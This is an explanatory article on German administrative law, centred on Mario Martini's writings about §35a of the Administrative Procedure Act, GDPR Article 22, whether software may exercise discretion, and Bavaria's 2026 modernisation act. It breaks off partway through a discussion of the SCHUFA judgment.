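# Mario Martini on fully automated administrative decisions and AI in German public administration

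## German law on fully automated decisions and Martini's work on it

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law who has written since 2017 about when the state may let software make decisions about citizens. Much of that work concerns §35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG), a single sentence that has allowed authorities since 1 January 2017 to issue some decisions without any official working on the individual case. The Act, which dates from 1976, is the federal statute on how authorities reach decisions. Before then, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976), the rules were spread across separate statutes, internal guidelines and court rulings. The federal legislature does not have sole power over administrative procedure, so the states have their own procedure acts, and most of them have adopted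 §35a.

### The administrative act

§35a applies only to administrative acts (Verwaltungsakte), which are binding decisions by an authority in individual cases, such as a tax assessment or a resident's parking permit. The concept goes back to Otto Mayer, a pioneer of German administrative law scholarship, who described it in 1895 as an official pronouncement that settles what the law is to be for the subject in the individual case. Ludwigs and Velling (2023) report in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that many lawyers still see Mayer's formula behind the modern definition in §35. Regulations fall outside the concept because they lay down general rules. Factual conduct, such as giving advice, is also excluded. An authority therefore needs no permission under §35a to put a chatbot on its website to help people fill in a form.

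For decades lawyers disagreed about whether a machine could issue an administrative act. §35 presupposes a sovereign measure, and Karl Zeidler argued in 1959 that such a measure requires an act of human will. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that officials exercise this will earlier, when they decide to hand a type of procedure over to the machine, and that this decision makes the authority responsible for whatever the machine issues. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, in effect sided with Bull when it passed §35a, which presupposes that fully automated administrative acts exist.

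### The conditions of §35a

The *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (Administrative Procedure Act), in Lexmea's online edition, allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

The first condition is statutory authorisation. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), part of a treaty between the German states, allows the regional broadcaster to issue fully automated notices for the public broadcasting fee that households pay. The clause, which has applied since June 2020, also repeats the ban on discretion and margins of assessment. Online vehicle registration has a similar basis in the Road Traffic Act. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, still speak of only a few practical examples.

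An authorisation need not be an act of parliament. A government regulation or a municipal by-law can be enough, but an authority cannot authorise itself through internal guidelines. How high the provision must rank depends on a constitutional doctrine that parliament itself must settle whatever is essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. Authorisation also matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle prohibits significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing of personal data, but makes an exception where national or EU law authorises them. The requirement also has a practical reason. Rebuilding the program after a change in the law can take a long time, and §35a leaves it to the lawmaker to decide in which fields that delay is tolerable.

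Discretion (Ermessen) is an authority's legal freedom to choose whether to act, or which of several lawful results to adopt. For example, if the law says an authority may have a wrongly parked car towed, the authority may also leave it there. In a bound decision, by contrast, the statute fixes the result once the facts are established.

A margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum) concerns the step before that, deciding whether the facts fit an open legal term. When an authority judges which applicant is the most "suitable" for a civil service post, a court will check that the authority used the right facts and standards, but will not substitute its own opinion. The Finance Committee of the Bundestag, which drafted §35a, excluded both discretion and margins of assessment because, it said, exercising discretion and appraising an individual case both require an act of human will. Zeidler's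 old argument thus no longer rules out administrative acts issued by machines, but it still limits them to bound decisions.

That limit is firm for authorities but much less so for legislatures, because the Administrative Procedure Act gives way to more specific statutes. A parliament that wants software to take discretionary decisions in some field can write this into the law for that field, subject only to the constitution and European law. Ludwigs and Velling conclude that the exclusion serves merely as a warning to the legislature.

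Seven German states wrote their own version of §35a, among them Baden-Württemberg, where the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) passed it on 4 February of that year. Six more refer in their acts to the federal text as it currently stands. Ludwigs and Velling thought full automation was probably unlawful in Bremen and Thuringia, which had no rule when they wrote. Bavaria left §35a's conditions out of its Digital Act of 2022 and in 2026 opened discretionary decisions to AI.

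An authority that automates a decision without authorisation acts unlawfully, but the decision is not void for that reason alone. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, relying on Martini and his co-author David Nink, add that the authority cannot repair the defect afterwards and has to run a new procedure and issue a new decision. If the automated decision called for discretion, the defect is also substantive, and the decision may be void from the start.

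### A tax reform and the two sister provisions

§35a was added to the Administrative Procedure Act as a by-product of tax policy. German administrative procedure has three codes: the Administrative Procedure Act, the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung) for taxes, and Book X of the Social Code for welfare. They are separate because the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own rules when the general act was being prepared. Legislators have since tried to keep the three consistent.

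In December 2015 the federal government presented a bill to modernise tax procedure, including a new §155(4) of the Fiscal Code that would let tax offices assess taxes without an official. The bill did not cover the rest of the administration, but on 11 May 2016 the Finance Committee recommended adding counterparts to the codes for general administration (§35a) and social administration (§31a). All three provisions took effect on 1 January 2017 and were meant to speed up procedures and save money.

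The provisions are related but work differently. Under §155(4), as printed by the legal publisher Haufe, tax offices may make, correct or cancel assessments exclusively by automated means, using the information they hold and the taxpayer's own statements, unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. §31a adopts this formula for social administration, where a typical use is adjusting current benefits across many similar cases. Both provisions authorise automated decisions without requiring any further authorisation, and the authority itself decides which cases need an official.

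According to the Finance Committee's explanation of §31a, an official must step in where there is discretion or a margin of assessment, although neither text mentions discretion and both therefore look more permissive than §35a. An official must also step in where a machine cannot match the facts to the legal term, which goes beyond §35a. For example, a statute may tie a decision to the "prevailing public interest" and leave the authority no margin, since a court can review the interpretation in full. The decision is then bound, and the wording of §35a lets software take it, although Martini and Nink pointed out in 2018 that applying such a term is beyond what an algorithm can do. Some commentators therefore want to read §35a more narrowly, but Ludwigs and Velling rightly object that neither the wording nor the drafting history supports this. The open formula in the sister provisions suits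 these cases better. It can also adapt as the technology changes, as Martini noted in 2021, because a reason for an official to step in today may no longer apply once the software improves.

In tax offices, a risk management program checks each return against criteria that the administration keeps secret and passes conspicuous cases to an official. Officials also review some returns selected at random. Taxpayers can have an official review their return by entering in a special field of the return anything they think needs human attention.

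### Facts that the program would miss

General administration has no such field, but the same reform added §24(1) sentence 3. Under §24, the authority must investigate the facts itself rather than wait for the citizen to prove a case. A program gathers only the information its designers provided for, so the added sentence requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider a party's factual statements if they matter to the individual case and the automated procedure would not pick them up.

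Suppose a tenant receives a broadcasting fee notice for a flat that has stood empty since a fire, and says so in a letter. If the program has no category for this, the authority has to take the case out of the automated run and have someone read the letter. If the tenant's statement changes the result, an official decides the case. Otherwise the case can return to the automated run, and the resulting act still counts as fully automated.

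Ludwigs and Velling expect the sentence to apply to many of the complicated bound decisions that §35a allows to be fully automated, since people in those cases tend to have something unusual to report. That seems plausible, but the sentence covers only facts, not hard questions of interpretation. It also doesn't specify how a citizen should report a fact to the authority. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer defend this omission because one strict procedure would hardly suit everything from car registration to student grants. In practice, though, how citizens can report such facts then depends largely on the design of the form.

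### Full automation, AI support and learning systems

Authorities used computers long before 2017, and the Act of 1976 already had special rules for administrative acts issued "with the help of" automatic equipment. Typically, an official establishes the facts for such an act and a machine then applies the rule to them. A procedure is fully automated when the software also collects and checks the facts, so that nobody works on the individual case. It does not matter whether the result is then sent by post. If a procedure sends every rejection to an official for a final decision, only the approvals are fully automated.

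A decision is AI-supported, rather than fully automated, when software sorts, scores, drafts or recommends but an official decides. For instance, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software since 2017 to analyse speech samples and help determine where asylum seekers come from. German law places few restrictions on such tools, and they are far more common than full automation. The danger is automation bias, in which officials come to accept the software's recommendations without question.

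The SCHUFA judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder to distinguish AI-supported decisions from fully automated ones. The case concerned a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank's refusal depends heavily on it. The case did not involve public authorities, but the same reasoning could apply to an office whose staff nearly always follow a program's recommendation. Such an office might need a legal basis for automated decisions even though its decisions are formally only AI-supported.

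§35a refers only to "automatic equipment" and does not distinguish between rule-based and learning systems. A rule-based system applies conditions that someone has written in advance, so the same input always gives the same output and a reader of the code can follow each step. A learning system derives its decision pattern from data. It may produce results that its makers did not expect, and the reasons for them are much harder to reconstruct. The distinction mattered little in 2016, and Ludwigs and Velling still described learning systems in 2023 as a stage that administrative decision-making had yet to reach. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found in 2026 that authorities mainly used rule-based programs in their decisions.

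### Martini and his writings

Martini came to these questions from the economic side of public law. His habilitation thesis, the second major thesis that German academics traditionally write, examined how the state uses the market to distribute goods. After a professorship in Munich, he held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer until June 2024, then moved to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich (*Prof. Mario Martini*, University of the Bundeswehr Munich). He is also deputy director of the German Research Institute for Public Administration, where he has led the work on digitalisation since 2016, according to his publisher, Duncker & Humblot. In 2018 and 2019 he sat on the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government on rules for data and algorithms.

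He has advised lawmakers and interest groups alongside his academic work. Martini (2017), in *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch „Moderner Staat*, answered questions from the Bundestag on how far the German state had got with digitalisation. The writings that matter most for automated decisions are these, in order:

- "Wenn Maschinen entscheiden" ("When machines decide", 2017), with David Nink, appeared in the year §35a took effect. It asks how fully automated procedures can be squared with the protection of the individual, above all under Article 22 of the GDPR.
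- "Subsumtionsautomaten ante portas?" (2018), again with Nink, has a title that means roughly "Are the law-applying machines at the gates?" It asks where automation must stop, both in the first decision and in the objection procedure, the administration's internal review of its own decisions.
- *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019) is a book on how the law should regulate AI whose workings outsiders cannot see. In the same year Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, outlined a system of controls for algorithmic decisions on behalf of the national consumer federation.
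- Martini, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Automatisch erlaubt?*, put five uses of algorithmic systems to a legal test and asked of each whether existing law allows it.
- The chapter on the digitalisation of administration in the *Handbuch des Verwaltungsrechts* (2021), a multi-volume treatise on administrative law, takes up the wider question of what becomes of the authority and its staff when software does the routine work.
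- An article on state liability, also from 2021, asks who pays when an authority's software causes damage.
- A handbook chapter on AI and public law (2023), with Hannah Ruschemeier, surveys where authorities already use AI and what the law demands of tools that only assist an official.

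## Martini's case for automation within constitutional limits

Martini does not think the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, forbids the state to let software make decisions, but he is concerned with how the state sets up such decisions. He and his colleagues separate these two questions most clearly for university admissions. They conclude that Germany may in principle distribute places by algorithm, provided the procedure respects each applicant's constitutional claim to a share of the places at public universities. If the software is to decide alone, the legislature must first expressly allow this by law.

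One reason to automate administrative decisions is consistency. In *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung*, Martini (2017) argues that algorithms do better in many settings than people, whose judgement fluctuates. He adds that algorithms are not free of discrimination and lack an ethical compass. The 2020 study also raises concerns about Europe's place in the technological race, comparing the continent to a Gallic village that resists foreign technology and gets caught in its own net of rules. Those concerns are about industry and give a tax office little reason to automate. Consistency is a better reason. Most of the 2017 article concerns private companies, but an authority owes everyone equal treatment in a way that an online shop does not.

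### The constitutional tests

Article 1 of the Basic Law protects human dignity, which German lawyers traditionally take to mean that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. Martini finds the same idea in European data protection law: algorithms should not reduce people to objects of a program's decision. His cautionary example is the catchphrase "Computer says no" from the British comedy series *Little Britain*. Lewandowski (2024), in *Zautomatyzowana decyzja administracyjna w niemieckim postępowaniu administracyjnym*, reports that Martini and Nink see a risk of degradation when an authority's automated processing takes too little account of the individual case. On this view, using a machine does not in itself offend dignity, and a program that grants an application based on the facts the applicant supplied hardly degrades anyone.

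Informational self-determination is the right to decide, in principle, who may use one's personal data and for what. The Federal Constitutional Court developed it in a 1983 judgment on the national census. For automated decisions, it limits what data a program may use. Martini and colleagues illustrate this limit with predictive policing. German police forces were forecasting burglaries by area from aggregated and anonymised data, which data protection law in principle does not cover. Lists that give individual residents a risk score, as in some American cities, would violate the right because the intrusion would be disproportionate to the danger the police want to avert. They apply similar reasoning to software that advises students, and conclude that a university may not endlessly analyse and recombine the data it holds about them. An authority therefore cannot feed a program everything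 other registers contain just to make it more accurate.

Martini doubts that people can defend this right on their own, because hardly anyone reads consent forms or understands the software. He wants the law to treat data protection partly as a collective good, with controls that do not depend on each person's vigilance.

Equal treatment, which Article 3 guarantees, is sometimes the easiest test for a machine to meet. In a chapter for Hill, Kugelmann and Martini's *Digitalisierung in Recht, Politik und Verwaltung* (2018), the administrative lawyer Ulrich Stelkens gives the example of procedures that pick people at random from a fixed group and impose a duty on them. Full automation makes that choice more objective than any official could.

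Martini worries about programs that assess individuals by the group they resemble. Such programs find correlations but cannot establish whether one thing causes another. He notes that teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, which does not mean that chocolate causes acne. A resident of Berlin's Neukölln district may get worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg. He also cites COMPAS, software used in Wisconsin to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, whose predictions missed the actual rate by twice as much for Black offenders as for white ones. For university places, Martini and colleagues therefore rule out criteria that disadvantage applicants without justification, such as sex or place of residence. A rule-based program for a bound decision is less prone to this problem because the statute supplies the criteria. It can still violate the equality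 principle, which also requires the state to treat relevantly different cases differently.

The rule of law requires that a decision follow the statute and that the person affected can check whether it does. Martini argues that this check requires knowing and understanding the data, the sequence of steps and the weight of each criterion. He compares checking a learning system to squaring the circle, since nobody can trace an error through it in the traditional way. As a first remedy, he proposes a duty to label the use of algorithms in sensitive areas. The 2020 study goes further for courts and calls for any program that supports a judge to be transparent and not to bind the judge, either in law or in practice.

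Lewandowski points out that an authority could combine existing procedural simplifications and issue an automated decision based on the party's own account of the facts, without a hearing or stated reasons. He cites Martini and Nink on the risk that this shifts the burden of presenting the case to the citizen. Stelkens adds that permission to automate does not allow an authority to skip a statutory condition because it is hard to code.

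Democratic legitimation concerns the chain of responsibility from voters to the deciding official. Voters elect parliament, parliament passes statutes and holds ministers to account, and ministers direct the officials who decide cases. Full automation removes the official from the end of this chain. Martini's answer for university places is to strengthen the statutory part. The legislature, not the universities, must in principle choose the selection criteria. The official's absence matters less when the statute leaves less for the program to determine.

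Stelkens develops the argument about people more fully. Citing Martini and Hermann Hill among others, he writes that lawyers often treat an authority's program like an internal guideline. The authority's leadership must therefore keep final responsibility for the program's content, even if a private firm wrote the code. In his view, a learning system may suggest corrections to itself, but a person with democratic authority has to decide which results are wrong. This is a sensible limit, though it protects citizens only if that person sees enough results to notice the bad ones.

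### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Paragraph 2 allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and, under point (b), where EU or national law authorises the decision. Authorities mostly rely on point (b), which requires the authorising law to lay down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

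For contracts and consent, paragraph 3 requires at least that the person can demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. Point (b) has no such list, so national legislatures have more freedom to choose the safeguards. Much of the disagreement about German law comes from this difference.

In 2017 Martini interpreted the article narrowly, writing that it covered only decisions made without any human influence and that a credit score merely prepared a decision. The SCHUFA judgment has since superseded his view of scores. Martini was dissatisfied with the article's narrow scope. He and colleagues complained that the Regulation set tight limits on full automation but lacked sufficiently clear rules for software that supports officials, although such software was very important in practice. They urged the EU to close this gap soon.

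Martini and Nink doubt that §35a satisfies Article 22, according to Lewandowski, who shares the doubt. The 2016 reform adapted the authority's duty to investigate but gave citizens no right to challenge an automated decision before the authority or to have an official reassess it. The gap is most serious where the law excludes the objection procedure, because the citizen then has to go to court to have a person look at the case.

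§35a cannot itself authorise automation, because it requires another legal provision to do so. The 2020 study's call for an express statute on university places fits this reading. Point (b) also requires safeguards, which a clause that merely permits automation does not provide. The most plausible reading of Martini's position is therefore that §35a is not enough alone, but that a sector statute, such as the Road Traffic Act, is enough if it contains safeguards or can rely on safeguards elsewhere in the law. Lewandowski does not report whether Martini and Nink would count the ordinary objection procedure as a safeguard.

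The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The draft turns the right in paragraph 1 into a list of permitted cases and makes automated decisions easier in contracts. It keeps the exception for national law with safeguards, so the requirement for German authorities would stay the same.

### A car registration under these tests

Online vehicle registration shows how the tests work together. Suppose a woman applies to register a used car. If the car is insured and has a valid inspection, and she owes no vehicle tax, the authority must register it. A program checks these conditions against several databases and issues the decision under §6g of the Road Traffic Act.

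In the standard case, the applicant meets every condition and gets what she asked for. The program looks up only data that the statute makes relevant, and it treats the next applicant the same way. Anyone can compare the result with the text of the law. Parliament set the framework and allowed the program to apply it, so little of substance remains for an official to decide. The Road Traffic Act also provides the authorisation relevant to Article 22 and something like a safeguard, since each automated decision remains open to re-examination for a month.

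If the tax database shows a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the program refuses the application. This is still a bound decision, and the program has correctly applied the rule to a false fact, so excluding discretionary decisions from automation does not protect the applicant. Treating her as a debtor when she is not one fails the test of equal treatment. If nobody reads her explanation, she also comes close to being what Martini calls a mere object.

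The duty in §24 to consider individual facts helps her if the online form gives her somewhere to state them. The month of re-examination is of limited help because it allows the authority to change the decision but gives her no right to demand a change. Correcting the database may only help with her next application. She needs an official to look at her case, and Martini and Nink find that §35a lacks a right to this.

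Stelkens suggests a design that would spare her most of this trouble, in which the program issues only approvals and passes every case that fails a condition to an official. The authority saves less money, but no citizen is refused without an official considering the case. For registrations, where few cases should end in refusal, the lost savings seem small.

### Mund's right to a human decision

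Martini sees access to an official as a safeguard that the legislature ought to provide. Dorothea Mund (2022), in *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung*, argues that the constitution already guarantees it. She derives a right to a human decision from the procedural side of fundamental rights and from the Basic Law's principles on how the state must act. She welcomes automation in principle because it promises efficient and equal enforcement. But she argues that access to a human being in court is enough in only a few cases. In most cases, an official must decide or at least be able to review the machine's decision, either because the program passes the case on or because the person asks for a review.

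Mund's strongest argument rests on the legality of administration. Article 20(3) of the Basic Law binds authorities to statute and law. Applying a statute means interpreting its conditions, establishing what happened and judging whether the facts meet the conditions. Software follows instructions that someone derived from the statute, rather than interpreting it as a lawyer does, and can use only the facts it receives as data. Where the statute leaves nothing to evaluate, the instructions can capture it completely, and Mund accepts that a machine may decide without an official. Elsewhere she considers a human decision necessary to keep the administration within the law. She also relies on the principle of fair procedure, which requires authorities to investigate carefully and to let the people affected take part.

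The case of the woman with the wrong tax debt illustrates both grounds. The program could not detect that two people shared a name, and she had no effective way to point this out.

Martini and Mund both accept automated decisions, and both want citizens to be able to reach an official. They differ over whether the legislature may choose a different safeguard instead. Suppose a statute provided for random audits, complete logs and excellent software, but no human review outside the courts. On Mund's view, it would be unconstitutional in most fields, even if Article 22 allowed it. Martini's approach leaves the legislature more room, because he considers whether the procedure as a whole takes the individual case seriously enough.

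Martini's approach is more convincing for approvals and routine adjustments, where a right to a human decision would protect people from very little. For refusals, Mund's conclusion is hard to avoid even on Martini's own premises. If degradation means ignoring the individual case, someone has to be able to consider circumstances that no programmer foresaw. Language models can now read a letter that fits no form, which weakens the part of Mund's argument that relies on the limits of software. Technical progress does less to weaken her argument from fair procedure, since a person may be entitled to be heard by someone who can answer for the decision.

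### How much authorisation a machine needs

Stelkens, by contrast, thinks the requirement of authorisation reaches too far. Traffic lights and motorway signs that adjust the speed limit to the traffic have been used to issue administrative acts for decades without an official or a special statute. Authorities also sent out automated vehicle tax notices based on data that other authorities had already verified. Lawyers accepted all this long before 2017. He argues that parliament's concern in 2016 was leaving machines to check what individuals say about their own cases. Where there are no such statements to check, this danger does not arise, so he reads §35a as not applying to such "simple" full automation. He would also exempt random selection and online multiple-choice exams, even though examiners normally have a margin of assessment.

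This argument is strong, because the literal wording would require a legal provision for every set of traffic lights. Even where Stelkens thinks authorisation is necessary, he would accept a sector law that permits full automation for all suitable procedures in its field and leaves the choice of program to the authority.

Annette Guckelberger agrees with Martini and Bull that an automated decision is attributable to the authority behind it. According to Stelkens, Martini and Nink object to applying to machines the attribution rules for authorities' use of private firms. Guckelberger also reads an authorisation as allowing automation without requiring it, so an authority may always give a case to an official.

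The scope of the exemption for simple cases depends on the purpose of requiring authorisation. If the requirement only protects against careless fact-finding, Stelkens is right that simple cases do not need it. Martini's data protection argument gives it a further purpose. A vehicle tax notice uses personal data, imposes a duty to pay and may involve no human decision. Article 22 has no exception for cases with simple facts, so the notice needs a legal basis however narrowly one reads §35a. Stelkens's exemption can still apply to traffic lights, because they do not process personal data.

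Stelkens could reply with his own reading of Article 22, which he treats chiefly as a ban on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits such as health or reliability. Calculating vehicle tax involves no such evaluation. He also thinks this ban would have marked the limits of automation better than §35a's exclusion of margins of assessment. But the article refers to automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that profiling is only one example, and Lewandowski has no doubt that a fully automated administrative act is in principle a decision under Article 22. On that reading, Martini's stricter view prevails for decisions about identified people, and Stelkens's broad sector permission is hard to reconcile with Article 22 unless the legislature specifies how to protect citizens when the program gets their case wrong.

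## Whether a machine may exercise discretion

The Finance Committee excluded discretion from §35a on the ground that it requires a human act of will. That reason is weak on its own. If officials can exercise their will in advance by handing a procedure over to a machine, as Bull argued, they can also decide in advance how the machine should use the discretion a statute gives them.

The purpose of discretion is a stronger reason. Legislatures grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and §40 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to use it in keeping with that purpose. Someone has to identify the interests at stake and decide which weighs more. An authority that fails to notice it had a choice acts unlawfully, even if the result is sensible.

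The courts can do little about poor weighing. Under §114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, judges check whether the authority stayed within the limits of its discretion and used it for its proper purpose, but they may not substitute their own preference. Review of margins of assessment is similarly limited. Unless an objection procedure is available, the citizen's case is fully weighed only once, by the authority.

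### Martini's position

People who defend the exclusion may mean that software cannot weigh individual cases, or that it should not be allowed to, however good it becomes. Martini's remarks mostly support the first claim. In 2017 and 2018 he stressed what algorithms lacked, from an ethical compass to the ability to apply a term such as "prevailing public interest". By 2021 he saw the limit as provisional, since he expected some of the reasons for involving an official to disappear as software improved. These remarks concern judgement in general and open legal terms rather than discretion as such, but weighing interests requires much the same ability, so he would presumably treat discretion in the same way.

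Besides technical progress, Martini requires a procedure that takes the individual case seriously. Ludwigs and Velling note that he and Nink connect §35a's warning to the legislature with the requirement of statutory authorisation, whereas they connect it with the exclusion of discretion. Martini probably thinks that authorities may not automate discretion on their own initiative, but that a legislature may allow it for a particular type of decision once the software is good enough and the law protects unusual cases. Ludwigs and Velling sound stricter when they call full automation conceivable only for bound decisions, and Mund would insist on access to an official in most fields anyway.

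The claim that machines are unable to exercise discretion has quickly become dated. In *Von der Digitalisierung zur Automatisierung des Verwaltungsverfahrens*, Parycek, Hunt and colleagues (2024) still thought that comprehensive support and effective, traceable control by AI were some way off. Language models can now read a disorganised file and draft a reasoned weighing of the interests involved. Authorities can test how good such drafts are, and nobody can answer that question any longer by pointing out that software only follows rules.

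### Discretion that already follows rules

Officials often use their discretion by consulting a guideline. Suppose a ministry tells its offices to fund 30% of the cost of a new heating system, up to a fixed amount, for as long as the money lasts. The statute may leave the grant to the office's discretion, but the official who handles an ordinary application applies the guideline without weighing anything herself. The principle of equal treatment also binds the office to its own practice, so she could hardly refuse an applicant after approving fifty others like him. Replacing her with a program would change very little in these cases.

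Unusual cases are difficult to automate because the official must consider departing from the guideline. A rule-based system recognises only the exceptions that its designers foresaw. A learning system can flag applications that differ statistically from the others, but these may be legally ordinary, and it may miss applications that are legally unusual. For example, an applicant with a foreign bank account may stand out in the data for no relevant reason, while one whose boiler failed because of the authority's own delay looks like everyone else.

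According to *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) from NEGZ, a German competence centre for e-government, a draft law on AI in the administration of Hesse would permit fully automated AI decisions, but would allow discretionary ones only where the authority has a settled practice for using its discretion. This is a sensible compromise for the heating grant. However, a practice stays reasonable partly because officials keep meeting cases that make them reconsider it. If software handles all the cases, the authority needs another way to notice that its practice has become outdated.

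Sometimes discretion shrinks until only one result is lawful. If a building is about to collapse onto a busy pavement, the authority can no longer choose to do nothing. Such a decision resembles a bound one, so one can argue that no discretion "exists" in the sense of §35a. But someone must first establish that every other option has become unlawful, which usually requires the same weighing of interests that the program was meant to avoid. The argument works best where the case is typical and the single result follows from a general rule, as it does under settled practice.

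The legal scholar Christian Djeffal would replace the exclusion altogether. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, he says it is not really a ban, since legislatures can override it. He would rather have §35a describe a good system for lawmakers and designers. For discretionary decisions, the provision could call for particular caution and for considering whether automation helps achieve the purpose for which the legislature granted the discretion. It could also list errors common in comparable systems, such as discrimination and a lack of transparency, and borrow safeguards from the GDPR. He sees a precedent in §10 of the Act, which already requires procedures to be simple, expedient and quick.

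Djeffal's second proposal is experimental clauses, which suspend certain rules for a limited time so that authorities can experiment and report the results to the legislature. A general clause would state the principles, and a second would adapt them to the field in question. Authorities would have to notify parliament of experiments that raise essential questions, and a central office such as the interior ministry of the rest. He thinks that such clauses could even replace §35a, and that they suit learning systems because these need constant observation, a point for which he cites Martini. Djeffal and Martini are closer here than their starting points suggest, since Martini's view of what machines are able to do depends on evidence that experiments could provide. Design principles alone would be less effective, because an authority can claim to have been cautious and no one can prove otherwise.

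### Bavaria's fifth modernisation act

Bavaria has gone further without an experimental phase. On 2 December 2026 its state parliament passed a package of measures against bureaucracy with the votes of the governing CSU and Free Voters. The Bayerische Staatsregierung had introduced the bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), on 15 July. It adds two sentences to the Bavarian Administrative Procedure Act. The new sentence in Article 35 allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely by itself ("Ein Verwaltungsakt kann vollständig durch automatische Einrichtungen erlassen werden"). The new sentence in Article 10 permits "the conduct of administrative procedures by means of fully automatic equipment" and "the use of artificial intelligence", both "subject to other requirements".

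This wording allows both full automation and AI support. It also allows discretionary decisions to be automated, because Article 35 repeats the first half of §35a but omits both of its conditions. In its explanation of the two sentences, the government presents them as clarifications and does not mention discretion.

In the debate, Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge of the state chancellery, named subsidies, public procurement, the approval of markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. He argued that AI gives decisions a broader basis of knowledge, and that courts also overturn decisions made by people. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports that the government expects faster and more consistent decisions but has not yet settled where and when authorities will use the new power.

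Johannes Becher of the Greens called the act a blank cheque for AI. He accepted automation in standard procedures but wanted people to decide cases that call for experience and tact. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move the bureaucracy into the courts. Stefan Löw of the AfD said only humans could weigh discretionary matters.

The most detailed criticism came from the association of Bavarian administrative judges, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen (2026), in a letter of 7 July. The association pointed out that automation does not remove any bureaucracy, because the authority still has to check the same list of requirements. It seriously doubted that an AI based on probabilities could weigh an individual case properly. It also asked which considerations a court should review if nobody knows how the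 AI reached its result.

Herrmann compared these doubts to opposing email thirty years ago. The comparison is poor, since email transmits decisions but does not make them. His remark about human error is much better, because critics should compare the software with real officials rather than ideal ones. Becher's charge of a blank cheque is slightly unfair, since the Bavarian Digital Act still requires authorities to check automatic equipment regularly for expediency, objectivity and economy, and to secure AI with suitable controls and legal protection. It also forbids them to enforce a fully automated administrative act immediately unless a statute allows this. But these duties do not exclude any field of administration from automation, and none of the duties the government lists entitles a citizen to have an official look at the case.

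For Martini, the loss of specific authorisation may matter more than letting software exercise discretion. Under §35a a lawmaker has to choose each type of decision that software may take, whereas Article 35 leaves this choice to the authorities. The government relies on the same sentence to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. It is quite uncertain whether the general duties in the Digital Act are enough of a safeguard when, for example, software refuses a building permit.

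The older limit survives elsewhere. A data protection bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, for instance, allows automation only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. Austria's National Council voted on 23 September 2026 to allow fully automated decisions and did not exclude discretionary ones. However, Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that most people who object within two weeks will get a new decision from a human.

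### Fourteen applicants for ten pitches

Herrmann's list included the approval of markets. The closely related task of choosing stallholders shows where discretion begins. Suppose a Bavarian town has ten pitches at its Christmas market and receives 14 applications. Under §70 of the Trade Regulation Act, anyone in the group an officially designated market is intended for may take part, but the organiser may turn applicants away for objective reasons, especially a lack of space. The statute does not prescribe how to choose among applicants. The town awards points for past attendance and for what a stall adds to the market.

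| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete and on time | A rule |
| Check that the goods are on the published list | A rule, except in borderline cases |
| Choose between points, a lottery and rotation | Weighing, once for all applicants |
| Award points for past attendance | A rule |
| Award points for what a stall adds | Weighing, stall by stall |
| Depart from the points in an unusual case | Weighing |

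Suppose all 14 applications are in order, with eight applicants clearly in and two clearly out. Four remain for the last two pitches: a third mulled wine seller, who has come for ten years; a newcomer who carves toys; a baker; and a candle maker who would have enough points if she had not missed last year's market through illness.

A program can count the missed year, but someone has to decide whether the candle maker should lose her place because she was ill. The value of each stall also depends on the others, since a third wine stall adds less than the first. So the town is choosing among six possible pairs. It also has to give newcomers a chance, because the Federal Administrative Court held in 1984 that a selection system may not exclude them indefinitely.

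A language model could rank the six pairs and write a reasonable paragraph about each. But if the ranking changed when someone listed the applicants in a different order, the paragraphs would do little to justify it. The town could avoid this problem by having software draw lots for all ten pitches. It would then have done its weighing when it chose the lottery, and would have to accept that it might get five wine stalls. But authorities might choose criteria because they are easy to automate, even where others serve the purpose of the market better.

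The cautious design in which software issues only approvals and sends every possible refusal to an official also fails when places are scarce. With ten pitches, each approval reduces the other applicants' chances, and four people will not get a pitch even if an official handles the refusals.

### When an official signs

Many towns would probably let the software rank the applicants and have an official sign the result. §35a does not apply to such AI-supported decisions. Djeffal calls decision support unknown territory for administrative law, although it can decisively shape the outcome. He wants the Administrative Procedure Act to set principles for it too. Martini has made a similar complaint about the GDPR.

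The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 partly closes this gap. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but the agency gave only general information and treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the resulting case to the EU Court of Justice.

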